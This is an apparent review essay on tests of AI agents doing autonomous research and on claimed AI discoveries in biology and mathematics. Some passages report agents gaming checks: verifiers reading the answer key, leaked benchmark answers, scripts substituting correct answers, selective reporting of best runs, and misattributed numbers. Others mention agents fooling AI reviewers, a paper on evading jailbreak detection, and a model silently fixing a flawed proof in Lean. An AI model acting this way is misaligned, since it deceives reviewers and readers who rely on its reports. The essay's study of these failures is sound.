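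A GPT-5.5 agent scored the reports. To check its scoring, an author of the planning paper scored six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the agent on 64 of 66 judgements. This is good evidence that the scoring was accurate for that paper. Chung, who helped design Station, is also an author of the planning paper, so at least one of Station's designers knew one of the answers very well while preparing the test.

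### The Supervisor and Meta Reflection

Du and Chung added two features to Station to stop agents from drifting toward easy questions. One is an agent called the Supervisor. Every other agent must send it a research proposal and promise to pursue that direction for at least 60 rounds. If an agent asks to switch early because an experiment failed, the Supervisor almost always refuses. It can't run experiments or suggest directions itself.

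Every 50 rounds, in a step called Meta Reflection, the system temporarily replaces an agent's model with GPT-5.5 and asks it to review the agent's work as an outside human expert would. The prompts include questions such as whether the agent has dismissed a whole class of methods after one failed run, or whether it has any research taste of its own. One agent had been studying how the game-playing network represents walls, which never move. After a reflection, it applied the same analysis to the movable boxes, which brought it back to the question about planning.

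When Du and Chung removed both features, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was largest for findings that require an agent to build on an earlier result, such as changing the network's plan by altering its internal state. This suggests that persistence helps, but the comparison covered only one question, with three runs of each version. Because both features were removed together, the result also can't show which one mattered.

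The reduced Station still recovered about three times as much as the best baseline, so most of its advantage on this question must come from something other than the Supervisor and Meta Reflection. The source may be the mixture of models, the shared archive or the freedom to pursue several directions at once, but Du and Chung didn't test these separately and don't claim that the decentralized design is responsible.

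Even so, this evidence for the elicitation explanation is stronger than the evidence against it from Ríos-García and colleagues, who compared two simple scaffolds. Station and AI Scientist-v2 used the same three models but got very different results. Station's instructions contain a lot of general research advice, but apparently no hints about the three papers' answers.

### What the agents received

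For the planning paper, the agents started with the trained network and the game. Someone had already decided that this network, playing this game, was a good place to look for planning, which is an important part of designing a study. For the paper on language models, the agents started with a trained model and tools for analysing its outputs. For the paper on memory, they had to train their own networks, and Station recovered only 41.9% of the findings. It often concentrated on improving the networks' memory, which is easy to score, and neglected the question of how they remember. The three questions also differ in other ways, so the supplied networks may not explain the difference in results.

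Contamination is the other main worry, since all three papers are public. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, and the models' training data end at various dates between January 2025 and January 2026, so some of the models may have been trained on it. Du and Chung reply that the baselines recovered little with the same models, and that simply asking the models for the answers didn't produce most of the findings. These are good reasons to think Station's lead over the baselines is real, but weaker reasons to trust the 62.7% itself. Training on a paper might not enable a model to recite the answer, but it could still help an agent choose which experiment to try, and Station gives agents many more chances to use such a hint.

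Du and Chung also ran Station on two questions that had no existing paper for the agents to rediscover. One concerns subliminal learning, in which a model that prefers cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too. The agents found that when this transfer failed, they could restore it by training only the second model's early layers. The method also worked for all five other animals Du and Chung tried. With eagles, the second model's preference rose from about 3% to 65%. As far as Du and Chung know, the finding is new.

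The agents also found that the transfer works best when training can change a medium amount of the model. A human team reported the same result after the agents' training data ended, so the agents couldn't have copied it. Later work found that the pattern disappears with better-tuned training, so the agents and the human team apparently made the same mistake.

These are modest but real examples of agents forming a hypothesis, testing it and interpreting the result without correction. However, people chose the questions, supplied the experimental set-up, and then searched the agents' output for findings that looked promising. Because the agents relied on experts to pick out their good results, they are less autonomous than those results suggest.

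### Whether the results conflict

The three studies agree more than you would expect from their headline numbers. A rediscovery test gives credit for each correct finding and deducts little for problems elsewhere in the report, while a conference reviewer judges the argument as a whole. A paper that establishes eight of 11 findings would score 73% on Station's test, but a reviewer could still reject it if its main conclusion didn't follow from them. Du and Chung scored Station's reports on their findings and did not assess whether a conference would accept them.

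Ding and colleagues think published claims are the strongest available check on an agent's work, because the agent can't choose the standard. But an agent tested this way gets no credit for good ideas that the human authors didn't have. The authors in a shadow evaluation can recognize those ideas, as Africa did with the result about style, but the grade then depends much more on the grader's opinion.

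Ordinary scaffolds did badly in all three studies. Station's Codex baseline recovered 15.4% of the findings, which is consistent with the reviews of the persona and alarm papers. The studies disagree mainly about how much a better scaffold can help. Station's Supervisor addresses one failure that Kirgis and colleagues saw, abandoning an ambitious idea after a weak experiment. Their 48-hour rule had the same aim, but a sub-agent could waive it, whereas the Supervisor is instructed to refuse. The Supervisor doesn't address the opposite failure, sticking with a bad paper despite repeated rejections, and could make it worse. A natural next step would be to run Station on unpublished questions and have the authors grade the resulting papers.

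*Into the Unknown* also complicates the division between coding and science. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that could do all the engineering but lacked judgement. Lee and colleagues removed much of the need for judgement by giving their agents a worthwhile idea and a full list of requirements. The agents still left out planned experiments and wrote papers that didn't match their code, and a poor choice of research question can't explain those failures.

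None of the main tests required agents to choose their own research question. The best evidence on that comes from Station, whose agents made 24 proposals that went beyond the original paper on the game-playing network. One of the paper's authors rated three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 for scientific interest, because they focused on details that would reveal little about how the network plans.

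## AI-written papers and communities of AI researchers

Systems that write papers for conferences usually choose their own question, within a theme that people set. Reviewers then judge the paper without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. This is an imperfect test of autonomous science, because reviewers often disagree and the people who run the system choose which of its papers to submit.

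### The AI Scientist at ICLR

The best-documented case is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built with academic partners. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe how it gets from a theme to a paper:

1. It proposes research ideas, searches the literature for each one, and drops those that closely resemble existing work.
2. It writes its own code and runs experiments in four stages: a first attempt, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. At each stage it tries several versions of the code and carries the best one forward.
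3. It takes notes after every experiment and uses them to fill in a blank conference template, section by section.
4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and then reaches a verdict that takes account of all five.

In 2025, Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop on ideas in deep learning that hadn't worked as hoped. The organizers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it, as they had planned to do regardless of the outcome, but the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the high-scoring paper reported unexpected obstacles to a method for helping neural networks generalize. The other two, on mislabelled data and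 pest detection, weren't good enough to be accepted.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so the system's rate of one in three was below average, but three papers are too few to show that the system is worse than a typical entrant. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers and concluded that none would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the paper described, and that the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have written the same three papers, along with many others and at greater cost. That's true, and it supports their claim that no person wrote any of the science, but the success rate still applies only to papers that had passed a human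 check. Misdescribing the code was among the most common integrity failures in *Into the Unknown*, so the check may have removed many of the worst papers.

### How much an acceptance proves

Even a fair sample of papers would give a noisy result. NeurIPS organizers have twice sent some submissions to two separate committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Lu and colleagues report that in the 2021 experiment, one committee rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted and accepted 17% of the papers the other rejected.

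Suppose one committee would reject every paper a system writes, but each paper has a 17% chance of being accepted by another committee. A team that submits three papers to the second committee has a 1 − 0.83³ chance of at least one acceptance, or about 43%. With ten papers, the chance is 84%. These figures assume that AI papers resemble ordinary human rejects, some of which are nearly good enough. A team with much worse papers would have to submit more to have the same chance. Either way, one acceptance is poor evidence unless the team says how many papers it submitted and how many it discarded.

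Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports a better ratio for Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute. In 2025, reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of the four Carl papers they considered. The amount of human input varied between papers, however, so the result doesn't show what Carl can do alone. Another AI system, Zochi, got a paper into the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading language processing conference that is much more selective. People helped with the manuscript. Help with wording or figures wouldn't count as correcting the substance, but the acceptance alone doesn't show which contributions were the system's and which were theirs.

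Kirgis and colleagues devised their shadow evaluations partly because they consider blind peer review overstretched, random and often poor in quality.

### AI reviewers

Some teams have turned to AI reviewers, which are inexpensive and don't tire. One system, FARS, mass-produces short papers, and an AI reviewer scores them. How informative those scores are depends on the kinds of mistakes the reviewer makes.

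Lu and colleagues tested their own automated reviewer on real ICLR submissions and report that it does about as well as people. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often a reviewer accepts papers that deserve it and how often it rejects papers that don't. On papers from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, the automated reviewer and the human committees both scored 66%, but they tended to make opposite kinds of errors.

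| Reviewer | Accepted papers that it rejected | Rejected papers that it accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 17% | 52% |

The automated reviewer accepted half of the papers that the conference had rejected. For a system that can produce hundreds of papers, accepting bad papers is a more serious error than rejecting good ones. Lu and colleagues also used their reviewer to show that the AI Scientist's papers improve as the underlying models do. That trend could be real even if the reviewer is too lenient, but newer models may also have become better at writing the kind of paper it rates highly.

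In a smaller project, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent had even more control over its choice of question. It wrote five papers on questions it had formulated itself, with no research input from people beyond a sentence or two to set the area. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, but not good enough for a main conference, and rated them low for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions. If they were as lenient as Lu and colleagues' reviewer, the low ratings are more believable than the favourable ones.

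### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Its organizers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* as the first conference of its kind, with people as co-authors and co-reviewers. AI reviewers passed 80 of the 315 submissions, and human reviewers helped the organizers choose 48 of those, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. One of the three prize-winning papers examined whether an AI agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

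Because all the submissions came from AI, the 15% that were accepted could still be below the standard of an ordinary conference. The entry rules required only that AI do enough of the work to resemble a lead author, so human co-authors could have contributed a great deal to any given paper. The conference was most useful as a public record, because anyone can read the submissions alongside the AI and human reviews.

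One of the accepted papers came from the only one of Trehan and Chopra's four projects that succeeded. They had assigned separate stages of research, from the idea to the finished paper, to six agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. The paper describes how better safety training can defeat one way of detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. It passed both AI and human review. Most such claims leave out the failures needed to calculate a success rate. Trehan and Chopra reported theirs, and their rate of one in four, with 2025 models and a friendly venue, is not impressive.

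### 936 agents on alphaXiv

The largest experiment so far ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). The resulting study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, is also a preprint. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led it, so the people who ran the platform also assessed what happened on it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives a detailed account.

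It began with one laboratory and grew to 35, which together ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about training and examining small language models, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Times Higher Education reports that people picked broad research themes, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Typically one agent took a study from the literature review to publication and traded criticism and code with others. People also supplied the computers and set the budgets, but they weren't supposed to write code, debug or edit papers.

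If they kept to those rules, the agents were doing autonomous science on a large scale, whatever its quality. But according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), the laboratories reported their own interventions, and nobody fully verified the reports. The research was also all computational, so it provides no evidence about work with instruments.

Some of the agents' habits would be welcome in human science. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. After the community began giving negative results the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often.

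### More rigour, less novelty

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints on similar subjects from the same months. Two Gemini models did the judging. They read the full text with the authors' details removed, but didn't run any code. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives these average scores out of 10:

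| Criterion | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The large lead in rigour is less general than it looks. Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Scores for papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from those for the human preprints. This fits the elicitation explanation, since a laboratory's procedure seems to have mattered a great deal. However, the laboratories also differed in other ways.

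The judges may also be unreliable. Elsewhere in the study, Ahmad and colleagues tried 21 configurations of AI judges that read only a paper's text, and every one failed a sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. Such a judge may reward a paper for looking careful. The agents had kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, and papers with so much documentation could easily look more rigorous than a typical human preprint, though some probably were more rigorous.

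The difference in novelty is small in these scores but was much larger in a second comparison. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject. About 90% of the human papers (89% according to Times Higher Education) introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

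However, the human papers in this comparison had all been accepted at major conferences, whose reviewers look for something new. The agents' studies had not been selected this way. Including human papers that those conferences rejected would make the comparison fairer and probably shrink the gap. The equal credit for negative results may also have given the agents less reason to look for fixes. But Ahmad and colleagues note that where agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Choice of topic can't explain that difference, although selection by the conferences still might.

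The agents' community also did little to make up for the limits of its members. Agents that built on one another's results could produce ideas that no single agent would have had, but their chains of citations were no deeper than chance would predict. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. This is a sensible way to improve one approach, but it makes finding a different one much harder.

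### Reading a paper and running its code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. According to Maier, when the journal ran out of credit and its referees stopped, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes it found a serious flaw in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

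The editor posted a warning. Less than two minutes later, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. An objection from these referees was therefore almost no evidence that a paper was still broken.

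A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data to find out which were right. The scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). These are percentages of criticisms, not papers, so they don't mean that half of the agents' papers were wrong. Nobody could tell which major criticisms would overturn a paper's main conclusion until the editor ran the scripts.

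This result supports the verifiability explanation, since the same community of agents was unreliable when it had only prose to go on and much better when it could run a program. The rest of the study supports it too. When agents recomputed headline findings from saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested, but they were poor at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. If the town tried later start times in four schools and saw no clear change in absences, it might have needed more schools to detect an effect. The alarm paper in the shadow evaluations similarly treated a few failed attempts as proof of a general impossibility.

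The agents sometimes mistook technical failures in their own setup for discoveries. In one case, the plotting code may have worked perfectly, but the agents used it to present thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as evidence that a model's ability to improve itself had "collapsed".

Ahmad and colleagues expect better models to remove many of the coding errors, but think that original questions and durable conclusions still depend on people. Their study supports the second claim for the agents they ran. It provides little evidence about the next generation, especially since the one laboratory with a careful procedure did much better than the others.

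### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The numbers in an AI-written paper may also not be real. In 2025, MLR-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning research, reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the agents were much weaker than current ones. It also combines results that an agent made up with results from faulty experiments.

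Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, separated such cases for the newer agents in *Into the Unknown*. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the agents' papers and tried to trace each one to the agent's own files. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings rather than results, which left 211.

| What the annotators found | Numbers |
| --- | --- |
| The files support the number | 158 |
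| The number appears in the files, but as a different result | 47 |
| The number doesn't appear as a result in the files | 6 |

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were in the records but were measurements of something else. Adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample lowers this to 81%. One paper reported the baseline's accuracy as that of the new method, which was supposed to beat it. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching record was of a step that took 1.57 seconds. The six numbers missing from the records weren't necessarily invented either, because an agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it.

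This changes what a checker has to do. The obvious check is to search the files for each number, but that accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because long experiments leave so many numbers lying around. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also compares words:

1. It collects the set *C* of informative words around the number in the paper, and the set *E* of words that label a matching number in the files.
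2. It scores the overlap as *s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|), where the bars mean the number of words in a set. If the sentence has nine such words, the label has four, and three are the same, then *s* = 3/√(10 × 9), or about 0.32.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are the same number with its last digits slightly changed.
4. It certifies the number only if *s* is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

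The annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certificates. But the program certifies only about 23% of results, and most uncertified numbers are fine, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of misconduct. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

A certificate also can't detect selective reporting, because the chosen number is real and correctly labelled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 test in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents barely mentioned this selection or left it out, and little of the improvement remained once the evaluator corrected for it.

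*Beyond fabrication* also helps settle a doubt about *Into the Unknown*, whose judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave its own papers the best marks for integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Opus passed 12 on integrity where Astra had passed six, so the pass rates clearly depend on the judge. But Opus also rated OpenAI's agents best on integrity, so Astra's lead over Anthropic's agents is unlikely to reflect only a preference for its own work.

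The results for Opus 5.5 as an author are less reassuring. Astra had passed it on about 90% of the integrity questions, but the tracing program certified only 14% of its numbers, compared with 76% of Astra's and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra checked only a few headline numbers in each paper, and Opus 5.5 may have been careful with those and careless with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 14 of its uncertified numbers by hand. Some were correct but appeared in sentences crowded with other figures, and others weren't in any file. They treat the explanation for the low rate as a hypothesis until someone labels a larger sample of Opus 5.5's papers.

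## Reported discoveries in the natural sciences and mathematics

A single sound discovery would show that an AI system can do research, even if other systems have written many bad papers. But companies announce their successes and rarely say how many attempts failed. The systems also contributed very different amounts to the discoveries credited to them. In some cases, people chose the question, did the experiments and picked out the one good result. How much a discovery shows about AI's ability therefore depends on who did what, what was new and who checked it.

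### Robin, Co-Scientist and Kosmos

Two of the best-known systems, Robin and Co-Scientist, date from 2025, although *Nature* published papers on them in 2026. Scientists at FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, asked Robin for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People did the laboratory work, testing the suggested drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results, requested a follow-up experiment and chose more drugs. Robin did most of the reasoning after the scientists chose the disease. The best drug in these tests was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, but many drugs that work on cells fail in patients.

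Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. His team had worked out the answer over several years but hadn't published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis matched the team's answer, which was that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. This resembles a shadow evaluation, but the system had access to an earlier paper from the team about the DNA's use of virus tails, so the remaining step was smaller than it first appeared.

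Kosmos, an AI system from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a goal from scientists, then analyses the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. It does no new experiments. Its developers reported seven discoveries, three of which matched findings that people had already made. Scientists who checked a sample of statements from its reports judged 79% accurate. They judged about 86% of the statements based on data analysis accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted and combined results. These figures are from 2025, and newer models may do better, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI had mastered coding but not science.

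### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the search. Anthropic's biologists asked the agents to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and reported to the scientists that it had found a new system. They then analysed the finding and tested it in the laboratory.

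The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. But nobody has shown what the new system does, and Anthropic hasn't published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself, so only the pattern around it would be new.

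Some biologists found the announcement exaggerated. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) quotes a widely shared post in which one of them wrote that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Scientists still have to find out what the enzyme does and whether they can make it do anything useful, which could take much longer than 21 hours.

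That is a fair objection to the size of the discovery, but it doesn't show that the agents contributed little. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data, which he called a real shift. Agents did this badly in most of the tests described earlier. Still, the biologist Ilya Finkelstein points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They decided that this family of enzymes was worth searching. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many other reports the agents filed and what became of them.

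Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The group used data from the same experiment that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes.

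Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work was unpublished. He told CNN he can't show that Anthropic took his work. Information about it may have reached the model in training, but he thinks it more likely that the search involved more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The two groups may also have reached the same result independently, which is common in science.

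If Claude had only the broad prompt and no access to Mestre's drafts, it found in 21 hours something that specialists had been studying for four years. That would be an impressive result in an accidental test on an unpublished question. If the drafts influenced the model, the episode is hardly evidence of discovery. NDTV reports no established evidence that they did, but outsiders can't inspect the training data. Mestre has since begun winding down his projects with Claude and is moving to other companies' models.

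### Schwartz's 36 manuscripts

Schwartz is more open about how much people contributed to his projects. He built BootLoops, a free toolkit for exact calculations, with Claude's help. In particle physics, it computed 30 difficult integrals, 15 of which nobody had calculated before, according to NDTV Profit. The same equations appear in many other fields, and within three months the work had produced 36 manuscripts in 18 of them. One analysed 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations and found signs of gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one. Another project produced a database of word stress in 6,072 languages.

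Schwartz chose the approach and Claude did most of the calculation, but the questions often needed an expert. An ecologist told Schwartz that colleagues would probably meet one finding about forests "with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. Most of the 18 fields are outside Schwartz's own, and he admits that he can't reliably check Claude's work in them. The number of manuscripts is therefore good evidence of speed and breadth but weak evidence of how many important results they contain, which specialists in each field still have to judge.

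Claude needs less help when a laboratory can quickly check its answer. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Opus 5 was given a contract laboratory's raw files on two chemical samples and a two-sentence prompt. It reported on the samples in 23 and 19 minutes, and measured a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. A chemist would need 30 minutes to an hour for each sample, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude also designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, and two outside laboratories tested them. These tests are stronger evidence than Anthropic's word alone, although Anthropic reported the results itself.

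Anthropic acknowledges that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where results can be checked fairly quickly, as the verifiability explanation predicts. Novelty is harder to check than binding or purity. Google DeepMind announced more than two million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them promising enough to make. According to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos*, two chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a random sample and found no truly novel compounds, only many variations on known ones. DeepMind answered that it had checked every structure for novelty, and that many useful materials came from swapping a single atom. The two sides could agree on every structure and still disagree about what counts as a discovery. The crystals came from a specialized predictive model rather than an agent, but an agent's discoveries would raise the same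 problem.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The results in mathematics are much harder to dismiss as minor. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of them.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Two of the problem's four official versions allow an outside force to push the fluid, provided the force is smooth. For a fluid with a density of 1, the force is

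*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*Δ*u*

where *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure and *ν* the viscosity, or internal friction. Mathematicians can write down almost any flow that doesn't compress the fluid and calculate the force that would produce it. The difficulty is that when speeds grow without limit, the terms on the right usually do too, and so does the force. The solution needs a flow in which these enormous terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The agents found one, a vortex that gets longer, thinner and faster as it spirals inward.

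OpenAI's account shows how much its staff steered the work:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents running on a new internal model to work on all the open ones.
2. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups, so some agents tried to prove that a blowup can't happen and others that it can.
3. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
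4. Later, staff used the coding agent Codex to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

As far as this account shows, people supplied no mathematics. This is close to autonomous science, though someone else chose the question. The fourth step is the most doubtful, because choosing which insights to pass on can redirect research, even when agents produced the insights and software sorted them.

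The agents' proof relies heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had constructed blowups from an infinite series of layers, each with a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth. The agents overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Most human proofs also build on earlier ones, but the agents' success is weaker evidence that they could have devised the strategy themselves.

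### Buckmaster's drafts

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released results on closely related problems. He had worked on them for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using both Claude and Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that all their drafts had gone into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

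OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. The company said it was unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, OpenAI trains on the content of individual accounts unless the user opts out.

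Days later, after an internal investigation, OpenAI gave a firmer answer, denying that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could have affected its agents at all, even through training, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. La Opinión says that this covered prompts from the two months before the announcement. Those months include the pair's breakthrough on 15 August, but not most of the project. The results also give OpenAI some support, because the pair proved a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force, while OpenAI's agents proved one without it. Both teams could also have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy in published papers.

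OpenAI itself says it began the project partly in response to the rumour. Knowing that someone has probably solved a problem, even without knowing how, makes an expensive attempt look much more worthwhile. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that if everyone behaved like OpenAI, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until publication. Disputes over credit made matters worse. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to let him write the paper on its result, but only if Alpöge wasn't a co-author.

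These disputes also affect tests of AI. Shadow evaluations rely on unpublished answers, but scientists now routinely discuss unpublished work with the models these evaluations would test. A fair test therefore needs a record of which AI tools the scientists used and whether the companies could train on those conversations.

### What a Lean proof certifies

To check a proof in Lean, someone writes the theorem and each step of the argument as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written in the code is true, provided the axioms are sound and the kernel has no bug. This guarantee is unusually strong, but people often assume it covers more than the theorem as written.

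Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate the problem using the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor can be negative there. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of the argument, Astra returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original proof was correct.

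Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. One lemma in the paper needs four more derivatives of its input than it controls in its output, while the closest theorem in the code is weaker because it needs five. Another bound has a different form and a different proof in the code. They claim only that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

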